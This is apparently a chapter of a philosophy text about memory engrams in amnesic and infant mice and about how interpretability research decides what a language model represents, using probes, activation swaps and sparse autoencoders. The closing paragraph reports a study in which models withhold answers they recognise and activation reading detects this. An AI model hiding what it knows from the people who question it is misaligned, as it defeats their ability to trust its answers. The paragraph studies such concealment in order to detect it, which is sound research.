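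### Switching on a memory in amnesic mice

Neuroscientists call the physical trace that learning leaves in the brain an "engram". To find the cells involved, they can engineer mice whose brain cells make a channel that responds to blue light when the cells become active. Doxycycline, a drug in the mice's food, stops the cells from making the channel. The researchers remove the drug about a day before training and put it back afterwards, so only cells active during that period acquire the channel. They can later make those cells fire by shining light through a fibre in the brain.

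*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* describes how Xu Liu and colleagues used this method in 2012. They gave mice electric shocks in one box and tagged cells that were active in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering places and events. The next day they put the mice in a different box. The mice froze, as frightened mice do, when light activated the tagged cells. Mice that had explored the first box without shocks did not freeze when light activated their tagged cells.

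In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the method to mice with amnesia. Immediately after the shocks, the researchers gave eight mice anisomycin, which stops cells from making new proteins and so disrupts the process that makes a new memory last. They gave ten other mice salt water.

When the researchers returned the mice to the training box a day later, the anisomycin mice froze much less than the others. The next day, in a different box, neither group froze while the light was off, but both froze when it was on, with no significant difference between them. A day after that, the anisomycin mice still showed amnesia in the training box.

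The researchers also found that, in mice given salt water, the tagged cells had stronger incoming connections than their neighbours and more of the small spines where such connections form. In amnesic mice, the tagged cells showed neither difference, but they were still more likely to be connected to tagged cells in the next part of the hippocampus than to untagged ones. The researchers suggested that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while the stronger incoming connections let ordinary cues reach it. On this account, the drug's effect on the mice was roughly like the effect of deleting the pointer on the clinic's computer.

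*Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, a later paper by Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues from the same laboratory, calls such traces silent engrams. The success of these experiments, like that of others that reactivate cells, doesn't settle what kind of thing the vehicle is.

### Fears learned in infancy

Mice also forget naturally, without a drug such as anisomycin. In *Recovery of “Lost” Infant Memories in Mice*, Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018) gave five shocks to mice that were either 17 or 60 days old. Both age groups froze about equally in the training box the next day. When the researchers tested separate groups 15 to 90 days after training, the mice trained as adults froze for 61 to 72 per cent of the time, while freezing in those trained as infants fell to nearly zero at the longer delays. Each group had seven to twelve mice.

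The researchers then trained other 17-day-old mice and injected them with a drug right after the shocks to tag the active cells permanently. When these mice were adults, the researchers returned them to the training box and stimulated the tagged cells in some of them.

| Delay after training | Mice that received light | Mice that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 12 | 12 |
| 30 days | 9 | 8 |
| 90 days | 7 | 6 |

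At every delay, the mice that received light froze more than those that did not. They froze 14 to 24 per cent of the time while the light was on and stopped freezing when it went off. This was far less than the 61 to 72 per cent in mice trained as adults.

Guskjolen and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. Light makes all the tagged cells fire together, whereas a real reminder would produce a more complicated pattern. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, may also play a smaller part in infant memories than in adult ones. Some of the original connections may also have disappeared, in which case no stimulation of these cells could recover the whole memory. The researchers conclude that infant forgetting probably involves both lost storage and failed retrieval.

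Other researchers have since obtained similar results. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), researchers trained mice at 17 days old and used light to stimulate the tagged cells at 63 days, in a different box. The mice froze while the light was on. Control mice that had been in the training box without shocks did not freeze, even though they had as many tagged cells. *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting* (2026) treats it as established that infant memories survive but retrieval fails, and adds that strong reminders of the original event can also bring them back.

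*Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026) extends the method to a memory that does not involve shocks. Mice met an unfamiliar mouse and then went without sleep for six hours, which impaired their later recognition of it. Stimulating the tagged cells restored recognition.

### Behaviour without memory

A sceptic could say that the light produces the behaviour without recovering any memory, perhaps simply by making mice afraid. A surgeon can make a patient's arm move by stimulating the right part of the brain, but we would not conclude that the patient has remembered anything.

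Guskjolen and colleagues ran three relevant controls. Mice without the light-sensitive channel did not freeze, so the light itself was not frightening them. Mice whose tagged cells had been active in the home cage did not freeze either. In the third control, the researchers tagged cells while mice explored a harmless box, then shocked the mice in the training box the next day. These mice had learned to be afraid, but they did not freeze when light activated their tagged cells. This control is the most informative because it shows that stimulating just any set of cells in the dentate gyrus isn't enough to cause freezing, even in a mouse with a fearful memory. The test was small, with six mice in each group.

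In one of the 2015 experiments, the researchers blocked activity in CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, during training, so that the tagged cells were active but the memory could not form normally. Stimulating those cells later produced no sign of recall. In another, amnesic mice avoided the part of a box where the light came on. Avoiding a place takes movement, so the light was not just triggering a freezing reflex.

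The mice in these experiments may have remembered only that something was frightening, and not the training box itself. Another of the 2015 experiments gives better evidence of memory for a particular box. The researchers let mice explore a harmless box, box A, tagged the active cells, and gave half the mice anisomycin. They later stimulated those cells with light while giving the mice shocks somewhere else. When the mice were put back in box A without the light, they froze, although nothing bad had ever happened to them there. They did not freeze in a different box, box B. Mice that had received shocks without the light did not freeze in either box. The mice given anisomycin did as well as the others, so their tagged cells still had some connection with box A in particular.

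Nobody appears to have shown the same for infant memories. A test would be useful because the light might recover a fear of boxes in general rather than a memory of one box. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, includes work by Golbabaei and colleagues suggesting that new cells in the dentate gyrus gradually make its engrams less specific, so that mice respond to similar places in the same way. Infant mice produce many such cells.

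### Repair and the information in the tag

A different sceptic could accept that the mice have a memory while the light is on, but say that the stimulation rebuilt a trace that no longer carried it. There is good evidence that stimulation can affect whether a memory can be recalled later. In the sleep experiment, the mice could still recognise the other mouse two days later without any light, and the researchers suggest that the stimulation may have acted like a new episode of learning. *Optogenetics*, a review of work on Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment on mice with an early form of the disease, in which strengthening the incoming connections to the tagged cells restored both the missing spines and the mice's long-term memory.

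But such repairs may restore access to a memory without creating its content. In the 2015 experiment, the amnesic mice froze under the light but were amnesic again the next day, so the light had not made a lasting repair. The measurements of connections address the objection more directly. The researchers found the surviving pattern in brain tissue a day after training, without first using light to restore the memory, so the recovery procedure had not created that pattern, at least.

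A subtler worry is that the tag is itself a record of what happened. It marks the cells that were active during training, and it lasts even if the brain loses every other sign of which cells those were. Suppose a technician stuck a label on block 7,204 the day the clinic's staff created patient 318's record. Years later she could find the block by its label, even if the computer had lost its own way of finding it, but she couldn't learn from the label what the patient was allergic to.

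Similarly, the tag preserves which cells to stimulate, but not what stimulating them will do. Shocked and unshocked mice could have the same number of tagged cells, but only the shocked mice froze, so the fear must have come from something in the mouse's brain. The tag could supply more of the information about *where* the fear belonged, because a different box would have activated different cells. That is why the test in box A matters. The mice froze there without any light, so their brains must still have been able to connect the sight or smell of the box with something that the stimulation had linked to the shocks.

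### What the mice are disposed to do

An amnesic mouse lacks the ordinary disposition to freeze in the training box. It freezes when the light comes on, but that disposition is partly new, because the researchers gave its cells the light-sensitive channel. The tagged cells retained from training a disposition to cause freezing if something activated them. An amnesic mouse without the channel would presumably have cells with the same disposition, but researchers could not use light to reveal it.

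A superficial dispositionalist can say that the mouse no longer expects shocks in the training box, since it doesn't act as if it expects them and, as far as we can tell, doesn't feel afraid there. He can still accept that its brain contains a trace of the shocks. A representationalist can say that the mouse has a stored memory it can't retrieve. A deep dispositionalist can point to the surviving connections between tagged cells, which give one internal state a disposition to affect another whether or not the mouse ever freezes. The experiments are evidence that the trace exists, but they don't show whether storing it is enough for the mouse to believe anything.

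The memories in these experiments are not as inaccessible as Vera's. When the researchers returned amnesic mice to the training box, the tagged cells further along the pathway became active more often than expected by chance, though less often than in other mice. Strong reminders can bring back infant memories, and infant experiences that an animal can't recall may still affect its later learning. The amnesiacs who changed their rankings also seemed to be responding to choices they could not remember.

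No experiment of this kind could confirm that a structure has no effects, because researchers find the structure through its effects. They might do better to read it directly from the brain, as a scanner reads the sentence about giraffes in Andi's head. But they would first have to know which properties of the cells to read, and they would also face Mace's difficulty in saying when two neural patterns are the same.

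## What counts as a represented feature inside a trained network

Researchers can test functional counterfactuals directly in an artificial neural network, because they can record every number in it, change one and run the network again on the same input. A neuroscientist studying a mouse can record only a small share of its brain cells and can never replay the same moment. But researchers who study artificial networks still have to determine which of the many internal patterns are vehicles, and whether the network uses them.

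Most of this research concerns language models, networks that take in text and assign a probability to each word, or part of a word, that could come next. The text passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. As with Shea's smaller networks, we can treat such a list as a point in a state space. Researchers search this space for features. They sometimes use "feature" for a content, which is a property of the text such as being in French, and sometimes for a candidate vehicle, which is the pattern of activations that carries information about that property.

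Individual units turned out to be poor candidates because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Most researchers now look for directions, which are fixed weighted sums of activations. In the earlier two-unit example, the later unit responded only to how much more active the first hidden unit was than the second. That difference, first minus second, is a direction, and its value for the pattern (0.9, 0.1) is 0.8.

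A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a pattern of this kind. A researcher might collect activations from 1,000 French sentences and 1,000 English ones, then train the probe to find the combination of activations that best separates the two languages. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about which language the text is in.

### Swapping activations between inputs

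A researcher has to change a pattern to find out what it does. She can save some activations from one input and substitute them for the matching ones while the network processes another. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies such swaps in a network that receives two pairs of items, and should answer yes if the items match within both pairs or within neither.

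Suppose the network first computes whether the left pair matches and stores the result in some part of a middle layer. Given A, A, B, C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is no. Given D, E, F, F, the left pair doesn't match. If the researcher copies the supposed left-pair result from the second run into the first, the network should behave as though neither pair matched and answer yes. If she copies it from a run on G, G, H, K instead, the answer should still be no, because the left pair matches in that run too.

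This is the swap test in practice. If the swaps come out as predicted, the patterns for A, A and G, G are the same type of vehicle, and the pattern for D, E is a different type. Researchers repeat the procedure with many pairs of inputs and calculate how often the network gives the predicted answer. They usually check only the final answer, whereas the original test was whether any later step would change.

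The left-pair result may not have units of its own, so researchers use an alignment map to rewrite the activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back into activations. With two units, the map might use their sum and their difference. The pattern (0.9, 0.1) has a sum of 1.0 and a difference of 0.8, and the pattern (0.2, 0.6) has a difference of −0.4. Keeping the first pattern's sum but using the second's difference gives a sum of 1.0 and a difference of −0.4, which converts back to (0.3, 0.7). The researcher can then see what the network does with this pattern, even though neither input produced it.

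Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so they train one to make the swaps succeed. But a powerful enough map could make the swaps succeed no matter what the network does.

### Maps that solve the task themselves

Sutter and colleagues prove that this can happen. If the map may be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and for each possible answer, every layer must have some activation pattern that would lead to it. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

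Roughly, the map can recover the inputs from the activations, and so determine which answer the algorithm would give after the swap. It can then translate the swapped coordinates into a pattern that makes the network give that answer, even if the network never computed whether the left pair matched.

The experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The two smallest models never learned to do this. Yet with a complicated map, swaps in untrained models of every size gave the predicted answers 100 per cent of the time. In the four-item task, swaps using the most complicated map gave the predicted answers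 more than 80 per cent of the time in an untrained network.

Since an untrained model has learned nothing about who gives mangoes to whom, the map must be supplying the solution, just as the technician at the clinic could get "penicillin" from any two digits by choosing the right program to read them. When the researchers tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low, so it had not found a general way the models kept track of people.

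The counterfactuals are still true despite this result, since a network would give a certain answer if someone put it into a certain state. But if we can use a complicated map to find suitable states for almost any algorithm, such counterfactuals give us little reason to say that the network contains vehicles for that algorithm's steps. A functionalist therefore has to restrict which maps are allowed, as well as count successful swaps.

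Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which form new coordinates by adding and subtracting multiples of the old ones. In the largest Pythia model, swaps with a linear map became accurate at roughly the same rate as the model learned the task, while swaps with the most complicated map were nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify their intuition.

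The primitive-property view gives a partial reason for using linear maps to find features. The next stage of a network typically begins by forming weighted sums of the activations, so it can respond to a weighted sum without further calculation. But a network can also use information that takes it several layers to extract, so linear maps may miss real vehicles, though complicated maps may pick out vehicles that don't exist.

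### Features that change with the random seed

Probes and swaps both start from a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead produces its own list of candidates. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction has a number, called a latent, that determines how much of it to add. If **x** is the list of activations and **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on are the directions, the autoencoder approximates **x** as

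*f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**,

where *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the latents, most of them zero, and **b** is a constant. Training reduces the error in the approximation while limiting how many latents are active. One autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 49,152 latents, of which about 42 are active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent and try to say what they have in common.

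Some researchers hoped that this procedure would reveal the features the model truly uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, measuring similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. Each latent has two directions, one that activates it and one that it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if matching by either direction gave the same partner and the similarity was at least 0.7 in both directions.

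Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42 per cent of them. Two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

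The threshold of 0.7 is a convention. As with similar symbols, two directions could each be similar enough to a third to pass it, but not similar enough to each other. The amount of sharing also depends on the method. Autoencoders share more when they have fewer latents or use an older way of enforcing sparsity, and earlier studies using autoencoders with both properties found more than 90 per cent overlap.

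The model is the same in every run, so the disagreement comes from the autoencoders. Each may find a different part of a large set of real features, or they may divide the same activations in different ways. Paulo and Belrose favour treating the results as useful divisions. In either case, a realist about vehicles can't use recurrence to support the latents that don't recur. But the network could still respond to a direction that only one autoencoder finds.

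Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the size of the autoencoder instead of the seed. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then reconstructed the activations more accurately. Latents unlike any already in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its accuracy, so it had been missing information. For GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder had no close match in an autoencoder with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure".

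A larger autoencoder can also combine features that a smaller one keeps apart. Suppose a model's activations carry information about three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could use six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. Training rewards having fewer active latents, even though the combined latents add no information.

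Leask and colleagues tested whether such combinations occur by training a second autoencoder on the directions that the first found. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts associated with scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the latent's description from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and the study covered two language models.

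The result is strong evidence against treating every latent as a basic unit, but a representation's vehicle does not have to be basic. Readers can respond to the printed word "Einstein" as a whole even though it consists of letters. A model's later layers determine whether it responds to the Einstein direction as a whole, and breaking the direction down with another autoencoder does not test that.

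### Directions that the network itself reads

In the two-unit example, the later unit receives the difference between the two hidden units. A probe might show that the first hidden unit alone carries information about whether a text is French. The later unit would respond to that information, but a change in the first hidden unit would have the same effect on it as an equal and opposite change in the second.

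In a language model, thousands of units may read from the same activations, each with its own weights. Researchers can look up these weights, so they know that the network reads some directions directly. But the units often respond to several unrelated things, so the directions they read need not correspond to features a person would recognise. A recognisable direction found by a probe or an autoencoder may instead affect many units slightly.

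The clearest cases are at the output. A language model's last step scores each word by multiplying the final activations by a fixed list of weights for that word. If the model has to choose between YES and NO, the difference between the two lists is a direction. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) calls the score on this direction the margin, and the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Because the margin directly determines the answer, it is a good analogue of a psychologically primitive property for that final choice. But it concerns a difference between words, and the same direction would serve for any yes-or-no question.

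### Why a successful probe does not show use

Suppose the two-unit layer gains a third unit that is active whenever the text is French, but its connection to the later unit has a weight of zero. A probe could identify French texts perfectly from the three activations, even though the network doesn't use this information and would behave exactly the same if the third unit were always off.

Even an untrained language model almost certainly produces different activations for different texts, as Sutter and colleagues show for idealised models with unlimited numerical precision. A probe with no limit on its complexity could therefore recover any fact about the text from those activations. Researchers often restrict probes to single directions for this reason, but a direction can also carry information that the network does not use.

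The philosopher Harding tried to close this gap in 2023. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), she required that the activations carry information about a property, that the system use that information in its task, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. She included the third condition because accurate representations should help explain a system's successes and inaccurate ones its failures. The 2025 paper keeps similar versions of the first two conditions but drops the third, on the grounds that representing something correctly or incorrectly does not explain anything by itself. It also drops her link between representation and a particular task, which she included because she wanted a definition that engineers could apply.

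In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for counting a model's internal state as something like a belief, most of which are matters of degree. The state should be accurate, coherent with the model's other such states, and used by the model. It should also take a uniform form across subjects, so that a probe for beliefs about geography also works for beliefs about chemistry. They expected many unrelated structures to pass a test of coherence alone, so they wanted the standards to be applied together. They also acknowledged that on many accounts belief doesn't require internal representations. A dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel could ignore uniformity, since a robot could act consistently on what it believes whatever form its internal states took.

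Later work on these criteria has focused on use. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information may not count as represented if the area that contains it can't influence the rest of the system, or can't do so quickly enough. The third unit in the example fails this test. A unit that passed would show only that the network *could* use the information, a weaker condition than Harding's.

Even when a network uses some of the information in its activations, a probe may not show which information it uses. Park, Pyun and Jo, in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), trained one probe to predict the correct answer to a question and another to predict the answer the model would choose. The second probe was often more than 90 per cent accurate, and the first found the correct answer more often than the model did. The activations carried information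 about two answers that sometimes conflicted, and only one consistently matched the answer the model gave. The other was correct more often, but that alone is not enough reason to call it the model's real belief.

### Correct answers that a model does not give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that language models store but don't express. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they generated one answer by choosing the model's most likely word at each step, then sampled another 1,000 at random. If the answer in their database was not among these, they added it.

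Gekhman and colleagues then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's outputs, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another came from a probe applied to the model's activations after it had processed the question and answer. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scored higher.

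One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma's list had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, including "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Of the eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the probability of producing each answer ranked three correctly, the probability of saying "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. In 1,000 samples, the model produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

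Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40 per cent higher than the best score based on outputs. This is a relative difference, so if the outputs ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70 per cent correctly. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

Gekhman and colleagues report that for 9 per cent of questions, a model produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. The figure was 7.2 per cent when they also required the model to assign the correct answer a probability below 1 in 100. Using the probe to choose among the model's samples would raise accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, and also adding the missing correct answers to those samples would raise it to 32.0 per cent.

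These answers are less inaccessible than Vera's memory of the dog. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, so the model may still have a weak disposition to produce an answer that never appeared. The researchers also show the model each candidate answer before the probe reads its activations. This is closer to asking Vera whether the dog was called Bramble than to asking her for its name, except that the verdict comes from the probe instead of from Vera.

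The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned from its training that Volvo made the B58. That fact must have come from the model, unless the wording gave the answer away. But the researchers chose the probe's direction using examples with known answers, and there is no evidence that the model uses that direction. They could test this by changing the activations along it and seeing whether the model became more likely to accept the answer.

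### Knowledge behind a badly placed threshold

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already in a model's output scores. They gave the model Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, but the model answered YES every time. Yet when a valid and an invalid conclusion were paired at random, a probe on the model's activations scored the valid one higher in about 96 per cent of pairs.

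The margin between YES and NO did almost as well, at about 89 per cent. It was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for every conclusion. Moving the threshold made the model's answers 81 per cent accurate, and including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the versions with four and eight billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about one percentage point.

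Most of the information was on a direction that the model uses, although the probe detected a little that the margin did not. Ordinary cues could elicit this information, just as category names helped people recall more words.

This explanation doesn't easily extend to the Volvo case. Gekhman and colleagues compared how the scores *ranked* the answers. Adding the same amount to every score would shift them all relative to a threshold but wouldn't change their order. Villuri and colleagues did not rerun those questions, so their results don't show that a misplaced threshold causes the 40 per cent gap.

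Their controls show how a probe's accuracy can overstate what it has detected. When they removed the premises, so that nothing could follow from them, a probe still ranked 82 per cent of the pairs correctly, apparently because some conclusions sounded more plausible than others. Where the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one in different roles, accuracy was 59 per cent without the premises and 92 per cent with them. In those cases the model's activations did carry information about whether the conclusion followed.

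Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions themselves and found that ten visible characteristics of the answers, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which any reader could spot. A similar check on the Volvo experiment would test how closely the wording of the answers alone could reproduce the probe's rankings.

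Differences in question difficulty can also make a probe's results misleading. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes that read a different model's activations usually did about as well, because the same questions tended to be hard for both models. On factual questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of roughly 5 per cent, but they had none in mathematics. Difficulty alone can explain the results behind many simpler claims that a model "knows" when it is wrong, though not Gekhman and colleagues' rankings, which compared answers to the same question.

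### Words that a model is ready to say

A probe needs labelled examples, so it may find a direction that matters only to the researcher. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a method that starts from the model's own vocabulary instead. This method, the "Jacobian lens", estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's chance of producing each word, now or later in the text.

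The researchers calculate this effect at many places in 1,000 texts and average the results, because a pattern might lead to a word in one text only through some peculiarity of that text. The average reflects something closer to a general disposition to produce the word. When the researchers apply the lens to a set of activations, they get a list of the words that those activations would, on average, make more likely.

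Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model only counted, but in its middle layers the lens detected words that were in neither the prompt nor the reply, such as "halfway" and "done". They call the representations that the lens picks out the J-space. They report that only a few of its directions are strongly active at a time, and that most of the model's features lie outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning.

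This experiment is better evidence of use than a successful probe, because the researchers changed the activations and found a specific loss. The distinction between representations inside and outside the J-space also resembles Stich's distinction between beliefs and the states that merely help to cause them. The model can report the representations inside the J-space and use them in many kinds of reasoning. A representation outside it may record the part of speech of the current word, which helps the model write but plays no part in deliberate reasoning.

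The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss a concept that takes several words. Averaging over many texts may also hide a strong effect that occurs in only a few. The researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, so the model may still be ready to report a feature that the lens misses.

### What each account would count

The accounts of sameness and belief imply different tests for a represented feature:

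| Account | What a researcher would need to find |
|---|---|
| Functional role | Swapping the pattern changes later steps as predicted, without a map that does the work |
| Psychologically primitive properties | Later units respond directly to the pattern, through their own weights |
| Causal descent or origin | The pattern developed from an earlier one during training, which identifies it over time but doesn't show that it represents anything |
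| Content that depends on use | The network uses the pattern's relation to the world to do its task |
| Unexploited content | The pattern matches something in the world, even if the network can't yet use the match |
| Deep dispositionalism | The pattern is ready to affect other internal states in a way that depends on what it represents |
| Representationalism about belief | The pattern has the right content, and the model stores or uses it in the way that believing requires |
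| Superficial dispositionalism | For belief*, a stable pattern of answers and conclusions, whatever is inside |

The third unit, which detects French but has no effect, fails most of these tests. Defenders of unexploited content could still count it as a represented feature, since they allow a system to contain information it can't use. But they also need the unit to be part of a representation, and a unit that varies with the language may only indicate French, as smoke indicates fire, without representing it.

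The word "halfway" in the J-space is a much better candidate on nearly every account, provided that changing it alters the model's later reasoning in the expected way. A superficial dispositionalist could also count the model as believing* that it was halfway through, if it would say so when asked and draw the obvious conclusions. The dispositionalist would base this on what the model is ready to do and treat the lens only as a quick way to predict its behavior.

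The accounts disagree most about the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models never gave. In the Volvo case, Gemma assigned the same high probability to saying "True" of "Volvo Buses" and of "BMW Group". A superficial dispositionalist has little reason to say that it believed* the first and not the second. A representationalist could say that the model had stored the fact but could not retrieve it reliably. A deep dispositionalist would need evidence that the difference the probe detected affects some later state of the model before agreeing.

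Some models may withhold an answer that they could easily give. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gave eight models questions with four possible answers and read from their activations which answer each model recognised. The method identified the recognised answer with 70 to 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 28 to 40 per cent for questions whose answers the models did not know. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer, but fell to the level of an unknown answer after "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove particular knowledge. This is good evidence that the knowledge was no longer available in the form this method reads, though the model might still relearn the removed facts faster than new ones, as people do with forgotten pairs of words and numbers.
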